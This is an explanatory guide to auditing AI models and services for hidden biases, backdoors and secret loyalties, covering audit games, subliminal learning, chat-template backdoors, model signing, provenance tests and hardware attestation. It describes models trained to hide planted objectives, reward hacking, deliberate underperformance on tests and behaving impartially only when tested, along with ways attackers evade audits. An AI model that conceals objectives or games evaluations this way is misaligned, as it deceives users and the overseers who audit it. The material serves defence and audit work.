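Banerjee and Aarne distinguish systematic bias, backdoors and secret loyalties. A model with a systematic bias leans the same way whenever a particular subject comes up. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a specific phrase or a sign that it is working on government software. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger to advance someone's interests, and chooses when and how to do so.

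Asking many ordinary questions works well for systematic bias. If a model names vendor A in 46% of its answers instead of 30%, about 70 answers will usually reveal it. Now suppose the model always recommends A to users who mention a particular town, which happens in 1% of questions, and is otherwise normal. Its overall rate of recommending A is

$$0.99 \times 0.30 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.307$$

An auditor would need roughly 34,000 answers to detect a rise from 30% to 30.7%. That figure assumes the auditor asks about the town as often as real users do, and the auditor may never ask about it. A trigger could also be a meaningless string, and there are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, too many to try. An attacker can also require two triggers at once.

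A secret loyalty could be even harder to find, because the model might behave impartially whenever it suspected a test. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and awareness to scheme like this for an attacker, but may gain both in the near future. They consider systematic political bias the least worrying of the three because evaluators can find it by prompting the model repeatedly, though people will still disagree about what counts as neutral.

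### Games with a planted objective

Auditors can't easily practise on real hidden objectives because nobody knows which models have them, so researchers plant one and ask other people to find it. Anthropic's auditing game of 2025 used a model trained for reward hacking (earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well) and trained to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. In another game, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

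A game with one objective and four teams can't show which auditing tools work in general, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, including subtle self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation, and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

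The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour, so the researchers trained them not to. For some models, they used only examples of answers that did not disclose it. For others, they also penalised answers that did. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

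The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model and set its system prompt, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model checked whether any were correct. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Access required | Success rate |
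|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Messages and system prompts | 30.9% |
| Continuations of plain text, from many openings written by a helper model | Control of the raw input | 58.0% |
| Predictions of what a user would write, with a helper model | Control of the raw input | 53.2% |
| Answers forced to begin with chosen words, with a helper model | Control of the start of the answer | 51.6% |
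| A steering vector meant to make the target more honest | The weights | 22.3% |

The most successful tool removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text instead of answering as an assistant. Training the assistant not to reveal its objective may have less effect in this format. When the agent had to write its own openings without a helper model, the three tools in the table that normally use a helper did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent often ignored them. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

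Most users of a hosted service couldn't reproduce the best results, because a chat window doesn't let them change the raw input or dictate how an answer begins. Their results would be closer to the 35.5% the agent achieved with chat alone, or lower if they couldn't set the system prompt.

One planted behaviour resembles favouritism toward a vendor: the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that read or changed the model's activations helped. When the agent made the model predict what users would write, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. Using these predictions, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations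 of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

Tools that used the weights gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, but lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points on the models trained with penalties. The steering vector for honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

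The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and been penalised for confessing it. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who wanted to hide an objective could presumably use the same training method.

The scoring was also generous, because a judge that knew the answer could choose from ten guesses. A real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one, if any, was true. But a more capable agent might do much better than Haiku 4.5, and the researchers think further work on the tools would help.

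### Comparing a model before and after training

Auditors who have copies of a model from before and after a round of training can look for what the training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this without using any text related to the training. They ran both copies on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for each sample's first five tokens. For each position $j$ they averaged the difference:

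$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_{i,j}^{\text{after}} - h_{i,j}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

This is the same subtraction that produces a steering vector, but it compares the activations of two models instead of one model's activations on two sets of texts. Most of what varies from one text to another cancels out, which leaves whatever the training added to the activations on every text.

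The researchers interpreted this difference in two ways. They inserted it into the model's calculation on a neutral prompt and recorded which tokens became likely. They also added it to the trained model's activations as a steering vector while the model answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered model that had been trained to express a love of cats began writing about a "cozy cat coffee". Another, trained on false facts about baking, produced text that resembled a cookery manual.

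They then gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked what each of 33 experimental models had been trained to do. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the differences gave good detail less often, scoring at least 4 on a five-point scale for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that could only ask questions.

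If someone had fine-tuned an open-weight model only on praise for vendor A, this method might bring up A's name in a text about the weather. An auditor would need the weights of both the suspect model and an earlier version, which need not be the one from immediately before the suspicious training. In a smaller test with five planted falsehoods in two models, the agent did about as well when it compared the finished model with the base model from before any chat training.

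Minder and colleagues argue that experimental models are unusually easy to read. Every training example in such a model concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its error by representing that subject whatever the input. Removing the direction that training had added to the models' activations made them worse at predicting their training data, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests the direction came from overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training examples.

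Mixing in unrelated data makes the traces much fainter. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples reduced them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, none of the agents averaged more than 2 points out of 5. The dilution also made some models, especially a small Llama model, learn the planted falsehoods less well. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A developer that scattered some praise for vendor A through a large and varied training set would therefore be much harder to catch. AuditBench has the same weakness because its models also received narrow training.

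### A bias carried by lists of numbers

Reading the training data isn't a reliable substitute for examining the model. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some preference writes text unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on that text acquires the preference. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, produced a stronger version of this effect with steering vectors.

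In one experiment, researchers trained a vector that made a teacher model give a chosen answer, such as "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. They added the vector to the teacher's activations, asked the teacher for lists of random three-digit numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then trained an unsteered copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists. The copy became more likely to name the chosen animal, although its training data contained only numbers. This worked across four small open-weight models, whereas giving the teacher its preference through a system prompt had a clear effect in only one.

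Morgulis and Hewitt also tried whole sentences, including "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Training on the numbers consistently made these sentences more probable, but they remained unlikely. Results varied with the model and the random starting point. They didn't test brands, but a preference for one vendor's name seems closer to a preference for an animal than to a whole sentence, so it might transfer fairly well.

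*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that student models trained on a steered teacher's text always learned the teacher's steering vector, even when their answers didn't show the trait. The students' activations moved in the vector's direction, mostly in the layers where the researchers had applied it to the teacher. An operator could use this to turn temporary steering into a permanent bias. It could steer a model toward vendor A, collect text from it that never mentions A, and train the next version on that text. There would then be no steering to detect at run time.

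An auditor with the training data may be able to recover the vector. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the original model and trained a single new vector to make the number lists more likely. In a Qwen model, the recovered vector's cosine similarity with the original was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" but only 0.16 for a sentence about the world ending. When they added each recovered vector to the model and asked neutral questions such as "Who are you?", GPT-4o could often guess the hidden message from the answers.

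This recovery depends on knowing how the attacker made the data. It assumes the attacker added one fixed vector across neighbouring layers, and it failed in early trials on data from a teacher with a biased system prompt. Filtering the data isn't a dependable defence either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model told exactly how the attack worked still failed to remove the poisoned examples.

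### The debate over secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues that researchers have neglected models that secretly serve a particular person, company or state. Markets and public scrutiny can deal with loyalties that developers admit to, but detecting secret ones takes technical methods. As evidence, the paper cites experiments that trained such loyalties into open-weight models and hid them from auditors who could only ask the models questions. It also cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions, as Grok 4 did with Elon Musk's. The Grok case is weaker evidence because users could see the searches and xAI said it hadn't intended them.

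These experimental loyalties are simpler than the scheming that Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't carry out. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists loyalties that are always active and need no password among its three most worrying attacks. Methods that search for a trigger would find nothing in such a model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* likewise treats backdoor research as a natural starting point but not a complete defence.

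An auditor who can read a model's activations still has to distinguish loyalty to vendor A from ordinary knowledge about it. Any model that can discuss accounting software must represent the vendors who sell it, so strong activations in response to A's name prove little. The auditor could compare them with activations for similar vendors, but A may stand out merely because it is well known. It is also unclear how often a model would recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

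The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, from May 2026, gives five reasons why defenders have an easier task here than with models that develop bad goals by accident:

- Defenders can copy the attacker's training method and study the traces it leaves. The essay calls this a weak argument.
- An attacker will probably use an AI researcher to do the work, so the attacker's instructions may appear in chat logs.
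- One attacker is unlikely to compromise every developer, so models from different companies can check each other.
- Once investigators trace a loyalty to its source, they can stop that person from trying again.
- The list of likely beneficiaries is short, with perhaps 25 leading candidates, or 500 to 2,000 more if it includes everyone with enough access inside the companies.

The short list of companies a model might have been trained to favor is the most useful clue for an outside auditor. For example, a limited number of companies sell accounting software to small shops, so the auditor can repeat the test with swapped brand names for each one. The list doesn't show when the model would favor a company, so the auditor also has to vary the customers and circumstances in the tests.

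Chat logs and investigations help mainly when the attacker is an outsider or a junior employee. The essay's main concern is company leaders and governments, and it says that senior staff can bypass monitoring. A chief executive who ordered a secret loyalty could also control who reads the logs. Comparing models from several companies avoids that problem, but according to the essay, one company will probably pull so far ahead that no comparable model exists. The essay argues only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental ones, and that the leading companies probably lack the necessary monitoring.

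### Relying on someone else's audit

The shop owner can do very little of this without the weights, so the practical alternative is to rely on an auditor who had them and is willing to publish their name, methods and any payments from the developer. The audit report should list the parties whose interests the auditor tested for, because an audit for loyalty to foreign governments may not have included any questions about accounting software. It should also say whether the auditor saw the training data and earlier versions of the model.

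A clean result deserves only moderate confidence. Suppose the shop owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the auditor's method would find it 58% of the time and never raises false alarms. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 0.045$$

That is a drop from 10% to about 4.5%. With the 22% average rate for the hardest AuditBench models, the figure would drop only to about 8%. These rates come from a small AI agent working alone, and a skilled team with more time could do better.

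The audited model also has to be the one that answers the shop owner's questions. An attacker could have a clean model audited and then replace it with a poisoned one. To protect against this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, such as a hash of the weights file, and signatures at each stage of development. The auditor's report should include that hash so that anyone who downloads the model can check their copy against it.

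A customer of a hosted service never sees the weights file. If the model is open-weight, the customer's own auditor can compare the service's outputs with those of a copy whose hash matches the one in the audit report, although this comparison can miss slight fine-tuning. If the model is closed, the provider has to supply evidence from the machine that loaded the weights, as a later section explains. Any further training changes the hash, so the new version needs its own audit.

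## Getting authentic weights and running the model yourself

A user can avoid relying on a host by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a machine they control. They then choose the weights, system prompt and settings themselves. This only helps if the downloaded files are the ones the developer released, including the several files besides the weights that can change the model's answers.

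### From download to first answer

1. Follow the link from the developer's own website to its official repository. Anyone can upload a model with a similar name to a sharing site such as Hugging Face.
2. Download a specific revision of the repository. Check the files against the developer's signature or, if there isn't one, against its published hashes.
3. Compare the tokenizer, configuration files, chat template and any adapter with the official versions.
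4. Keep a copy of all these files, and install a fixed version of the serving software with automatic updates turned off.
5. Write the system prompt or leave it empty, then inspect the complete text that the software passes to the model.
6. Record the revision, hashes, software version, numerical precision, system prompt, temperature, cutoff and seed with each set of answers, so that someone else can repeat the test.

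Each of the smaller files in step 3 can change the answers while the weights stay the same. The tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens and back. If someone swapped its entries for the names of vendors A and B, what the model writes about B could appear as text about A. The configuration can set a default temperature or a penalty on repeated words. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the software adds when it loads the model. It can change the model's behaviour as much as fine-tuning does, even though the hash of the original weights still matches.

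The chat template is a short program that runs every time someone sends a message. It marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant, but it can also insert any other text. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 open-weight models. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the added code placed a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. In one experiment, the trigger reduced the models' accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. Accuracy did not measurably change when the trigger was absent.

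Someone could use the same trick to make a downloaded model recommend vendor A whenever a message contains "accounting software". The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans, so users need to compare the template with the developer's version themselves. Any unexplained condition that checks for particular words is a reason not to use the file. Inspecting the final prompt also helps, but it will reveal a hidden instruction only if the test message contains the trigger.

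Some people also share steering vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, by Crisostomi, Minut and Masi, shows that these can have unwanted effects as well as the intended one.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing software hashes every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. The user's software later recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

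A signature protects only the files it covers. Developers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which someone can change without invalidating the signature. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would prevent this kind of tampering.

A developer can sign models with a private key kept for years, but anyone who steals the key could sign models in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record of signing events.

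The log lets the company notice a signature it didn't authorise, though it doesn't stop a rogue employee from signing an altered model. The log also lets users verify the model years later, because it shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

Users have to check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under another name. The commands in IBM's *Signature verification* instructions therefore specify the IBM identity that should appear on the certificate. The signer may not be the model's developer. For example, NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, has offered a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta.

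NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in the catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face and advertises the newer Granite 4.1 as signed, although it still calls signing experimental. Red Hat tells customers how to verify the signed models in its registry. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google experiment in which Kaggle, the company's site for sharing data and models, automatically signed each model under the identity of the account that uploaded it. Such a signature identifies the uploader, who may not have trained the model.

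Even when a developer signs its models, the user usually has to start the signature check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification on the servers that download and run models remains manual. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* page describes checking the signature as a separate task for the user. A checksum catches a damaged download but offers less protection against an attacker who controls the download site, because the attacker could replace the checksum along with the file.

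A valid signature shows only where the model came from. A developer could give its model a hidden preference for vendor A, and the signature would still be valid.

### Converted copies of a signed model

Many people who run models at home download a smaller, quantized copy made by someone other than the developer. It is often in GGUF format, which packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. The developer's signature on the original files doesn't cover this copy. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but their signature would only identify them, not show that they converted the original weights faithfully.

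An independent party could check the conversion by repeating it and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether publishers provide enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained usable files, and the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148. However, no publisher had fully recorded the software environment used for the conversion, which can affect rounding, and only 19 had named the version of the conversion program.

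Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four of these repositories. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After adding two missing details (a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the weights), they reproduced seven of eight quantized files. On a different type of processor, they reproduced five of the eight. One compiler setting gave identical files on every platform they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text, so publishers could use it to make their conversions repeatable.

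For now, someone could hide tampering among the rounding differences introduced when a model's weights are converted to a smaller copy. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and a deliberate edit aimed at one part of the model evaded their statistical test entirely. Anyone running the model can avoid this risk by downloading the signed full-precision weights and making the smaller copy themselves. This takes more disk space but removes the need to trust a stranger's conversion. It wouldn't help if the original weights were compromised, because an honest conversion would preserve the flaw.

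### Testing whether one model derives from another

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model. Nobody verifies the parents that publishers do list. Parentage matters because a model can inherit its parent's faults. If an auditor finds that a base model is biased toward vendor A, models fine-tuned from it are suspect too. A hash can't identify these descendants, because any further training changes the hash.

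Comparing two models' weights can usually show whether one was fine-tuned from the other. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that run side by side. Their order is arbitrary and depends on the random numbers used to start training, so the units of separately trained models don't match up by position. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 500 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 500 of its parent.

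Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. For each layer, the auditor pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other, then measures how well the two orders agree:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} d_i^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units, and $d_i$ is the difference between the positions of unit $i$ and its partner. Suppose a layer has five units, and the first model's units match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the second. The squared differences add up to 2, so $r$ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders agree at least this well, so two unrelated models would reach this level of agreement about 4% of the time. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, chance is not a believable explanation for strong agreement.

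The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities of a chance match too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

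An auditor can set the false positive rate of this test exactly, whatever text the developers trained on, as long as one of the two models was trained in an ordinary way. But someone could disguise a copied model by shuffling its hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore designed a second test for disguised models. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The auditor matches the units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree, which they should do only if the models are related.

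This version produced values close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained one model's layers from scratch, one at a time. For 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. However, only those experiments support this version's false positive rate, which has no mathematical guarantee.

Both tests require complete copies of the models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model and compares the sample with a database of 37 base models. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons and found the correct parent of all 13 derived models in the main benchmark. With so few cases, these results are still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.8% and with missing one parent in five.

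In converted copies at 4 bits or fewer, modelDNA can't tell light fine-tuning from rounding errors, because the rounding errors are about as large as the changes made by the fine-tuning. If someone fine-tuned a model slightly to favour vendor A and published it as an ordinary 4-bit copy, the tool would correctly identify the parent model but could miss the extra training.

Tests on weights also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights and shares none with the old one, but it could still learn the old model's bias toward a vendor.

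### Tracing a model from its answers

Customers may want to know whether a company that sells access to what it calls its own model actually fine-tuned someone else's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. The auditor sends the same random prompts to the suspected model and its possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same first token. Prompts with an obvious continuation don't help, because almost any model would complete them the same way.

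The auditor then repeats the comparison with several control models that are unrelated to the suspect but similar in purpose to the possible parent. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%, the gap is more than six times its standard error. The auditor concludes that the suspect and the possible parent are related only if they agree more often than the suspect and any control do, by a statistically significant margin.

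In two collections totaling over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of those that existed. Since 5% to 10% of its positive results were wrong, a positive result alone is not enough to support a public accusation. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody was trying to evade the test. A company that knew about the test could alter some of its model's answers to reduce the agreement.

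Stronger evidence is available if the parent model's developer recorded the order of its training data. Models memorize recent training text better than older text, and models derived from them keep this pattern. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measured the probability a suspected model assigned to each training text, then checked whether that probability rose with the text's position in the order. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should show no such trend. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of seeing the measured trend by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

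This test gives a developer strong evidence that someone is using its model. An outside auditor can rarely run it without the developer's help, because few developers publish the order of their training data. The experiments used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training data order was available.

### The dispute over Solar Open

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that a competitor, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered its model in a national programme that required companies to train their models from scratch. As evidence of copying, Ko cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, according to KoreaTechDesk. These weights make up a tiny part of a model and rescale the numbers passing between its layers.

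The figure sounds damning, but LayerNorm weights tend to be positive and close to one another in any model, which makes their cosine similarity high. Suppose one model's weights are (0.9, 1.1) and another's are (1.1, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.1 + 1.1 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 1.1^2} = \frac{1.98}{2.02} \approx 0.98$$

even though the first model has its larger weight where the second has its smaller one. Subtracting the average of 1 from every weight leaves (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), which have a similarity of −1.

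Upstage responded the next day with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, which Digital Today covered. Its chief executive disclosed training logs and checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, later posted on the company's own GitHub page, accepted that such a similarity means little without a baseline from other pairs of models. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* then reported that the dispute was over.

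A baseline can also strengthen an accusation. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated pairs usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim. Even with a baseline, the choice of measurement matters, because *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found that independently trained models can share some of the structure that training leaves in their weights. An auditor should test many unrelated pairs with the same method before publishing a suspicion.

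Upstage could defend itself because it had kept its training records, but outsiders still had to trust that the records were complete and genuine. Cryptographic proofs of training, discussed in a later section, aim to remove the need for that trust.

### What running the model yourself removes

If you run a verified copy yourself, no host can add a hidden system prompt, apply a steering vector, adjust the logits or replace the model. Any political censorship or hidden objective trained into the weights would remain.

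The owner also has to trust the serving software, since a compromised program could change the logits just as a dishonest host could. Installing the software from its official source reduces that risk, as does keeping the machine offline, which also prevents unnoticed updates.

Most people would want the assistant to look up current prices, though, which requires an internet connection. A self-hosted model with web search can read the same biased or manipulated pages as a hosted one, but the owner can at least save and inspect every page.

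A downloaded model may also be less capable. Developers keep many of the strongest models closed, and a model small enough for an ordinary computer is usually weaker than the largest open ones. Before buying hardware, the shop owner could test the open model through a cheap host with questions whose answers they already know.

### Memory, rent and the break-even point

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the machine that runs it:

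$$\text{memory in bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Upstage's more recent open-weight model, Solar Open 2, has 250 billion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 16 bits each. Upstage lists four NVIDIA H200 GPUs as the minimum and recommends eight. Each GPU has 141 GB of memory, so four provide 564 GB, which leaves 64 GB for the conversation and other working data.

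At 4 bits, the same weights would need 125 GB, plus space for the scaling factors that quantized files store for each block of weights, so two H200s would be safer than one. Solar Open 2 uses only about 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters for each token, which speeds up the calculation, but all of them must be loaded. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 4 GB and can run on many laptops.

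Whether a rented machine is cheaper than an API depends on how much the customer uses it. The number of tokens per month, in millions, at which the two cost the same is

$$N = \frac{G \times c \times 730}{a}$$

where $G$ is the number of GPUs, $c$ is the hourly rent for each, 730 is the number of hours in a month, and $a$ is the API's price per million tokens. Prices vary between providers and change often, so take round numbers as an illustration. If each GPU costs $3 an hour and the API charges $1 per million tokens, four GPUs cost $8,760 a month and break even at 8.76 billion tokens. The server would have to process more than 3,300 tokens per second, day and night. If the API's price halved, the break-even point would double.

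A shop that asks 100 questions a day, at 2,000 tokens per question and answer combined, uses about 6 million tokens a month, which would cost $6 through the API at the same prices. Running the full-size model all month makes sense only for a company that has heavy traffic or is willing to pay for control. A company that buys the hardware can use the same formula, replacing the rent with the monthly share of the purchase price plus electricity and maintenance.

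Renting for a few hours costs much less. Four GPUs for three hours would cost $36 at the illustrative price. Downloading 500 GB at one gigabit per second would take a little over an hour, leaving time to collect the 1,000 or so answers needed for a baseline. The shop owner could then use a cheap host for everyday questions and occasionally compare its recommendations with that baseline.

Renting a bare GPU server gives the customer more control than using an API but less than owning the machine. The customer installs the software, loads verified weights and writes the prompt, so the server's owner can't add a hidden instruction through the ordinary settings. But whoever controls the physical machine may still be able to read its memory or change what it runs.

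| | Hosted API | Rented GPU server | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the weights, prompt and settings | The host | The customer | The customer |
| Who could still interfere | The host and its suppliers | The server's owner and software suppliers | Software suppliers and anyone with access to the machine |
| How the customer pays | By the token | By the hour | Purchase, electricity and maintenance |

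A company that rents out servers would find it harder to tilt answers toward vendor A than an AI host would, because it would first have to work out which model the customer was running and how to alter it without causing errors. A customer who doesn't want to rely on that difficulty can rent a server with a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep even the server's owner out.

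## Checking a service that runs in a trusted execution environment

On current servers, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the server's owner never gets. The shop owner could rent one and install a verified model on it, or use an AI host that runs its service inside one. Either way, the shop owner can't see the machine, so they need evidence of what it loaded. Remote attestation provides that evidence, signed by the hardware.

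### From the chip to the customer's connection

When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads, and each program can then hash the next one before starting it. The machine combines these hashes into a single value, called the measurement, with a rule such as

$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

Here $c_k$ is the component loaded at step $k$, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the values are joined end to end. Each measurement depends on all the earlier ones, so if someone replaces the first component, the final measurement changes, and nothing loaded afterwards can feasibly restore it.

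A language model does most of its calculation on a GPU, so the GPU has to produce its own attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's recent chips. The GPU starts in a protected mode and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs. It releases the keys for a session only if the attestation succeeds.

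The customer's software, or client, then requests the reports and sends a random number with the request. The processor and the GPU each sign a report with a key unique to that chip. The signed reports include the random number, so the operator can't reuse old ones. The manufacturer has certified each chip's key, and the client follows the certificates back to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts.

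A valid signature shows that genuine hardware loaded something with a certain measurement. To identify what it loaded, the client compares the measurement with a published list of approved values. If the measurement isn't on the list, the client has reason not to send any data.

The client must also check that it is connected to the machine described in the report. Otherwise, the operator could forward a genuine report from an honest machine and answer the questions on another. The software inside the TEE therefore creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and puts a hash of the public key in the report. The client accepts an encrypted connection only if it uses that key. Apple does something similar in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to an Apple passage reposted on ComputerBase, a device encrypts each request's key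 so that only machines whose measurements match a publicly logged release can decrypt it.

All of this depends on the client actually performing the checks. If the host also supplies the app, the app could display a green tick whatever the report contains. The shop owner should use open-source verification software, ideally from someone other than the host.

### What the measurement covers

A host that advertises Llama 3.1 70B could pass all these checks even if its measurement covers only the core of the operating system. According to Cai and colleagues, a standard measured start-up covers only the kernel, a small set of start-up files, and the options passed to the kernel. The remaining software is on the disk and is not measured.

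The host could replace the weights with those of an 8-billion-parameter model, add an instruction to recommend vendor A, or edit the sampling code to add 0.69 to A's logit. The measurement would stay the same in all three cases, and the hardware would sign it.

| Part of the service | What the host could do if nobody measures it | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Serve a smaller, quantized or retrained model | Measured software hashes the files before using them |
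| Adapters | Load one that favours vendor A | List each permitted adapter by its hash, or allow none |
| System prompt and chat template | Insert a hidden instruction | Hash the exact text, and publish it or show it to an auditor |
| Serving and sampling code | Adjust logits or add a steering vector | Publish the source code and hash the finished program |
| Sampling settings | Change the temperature or discard certain tokens | Keep the settings in a measured file |
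| Search index | Leave out unfavourable reviews of A | Hash a dated copy of the index and search it inside the TEE |

Cai and colleagues built a prototype that extends the measurement to the disk and the model. The kernel options contain a hash of the disk, and a program in the start-up files checks the disk against it. A changed disk would therefore need a different hash in the options, which would change the measurement. The serving program on the disk can then check the hash of the weights before it answers any requests. The same chain of checks could cover a file with the system prompt, the settings or an adapter.

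The check has to apply to the weights the program actually uses. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's design, mentions a demonstration in which Trail of Bits swapped a model's weights while the software was loading them. A correct hash of the file on disk would not reveal such a swap. The measurement therefore needs to include the code that loads the weights, and that code should hash the copy in protected memory.

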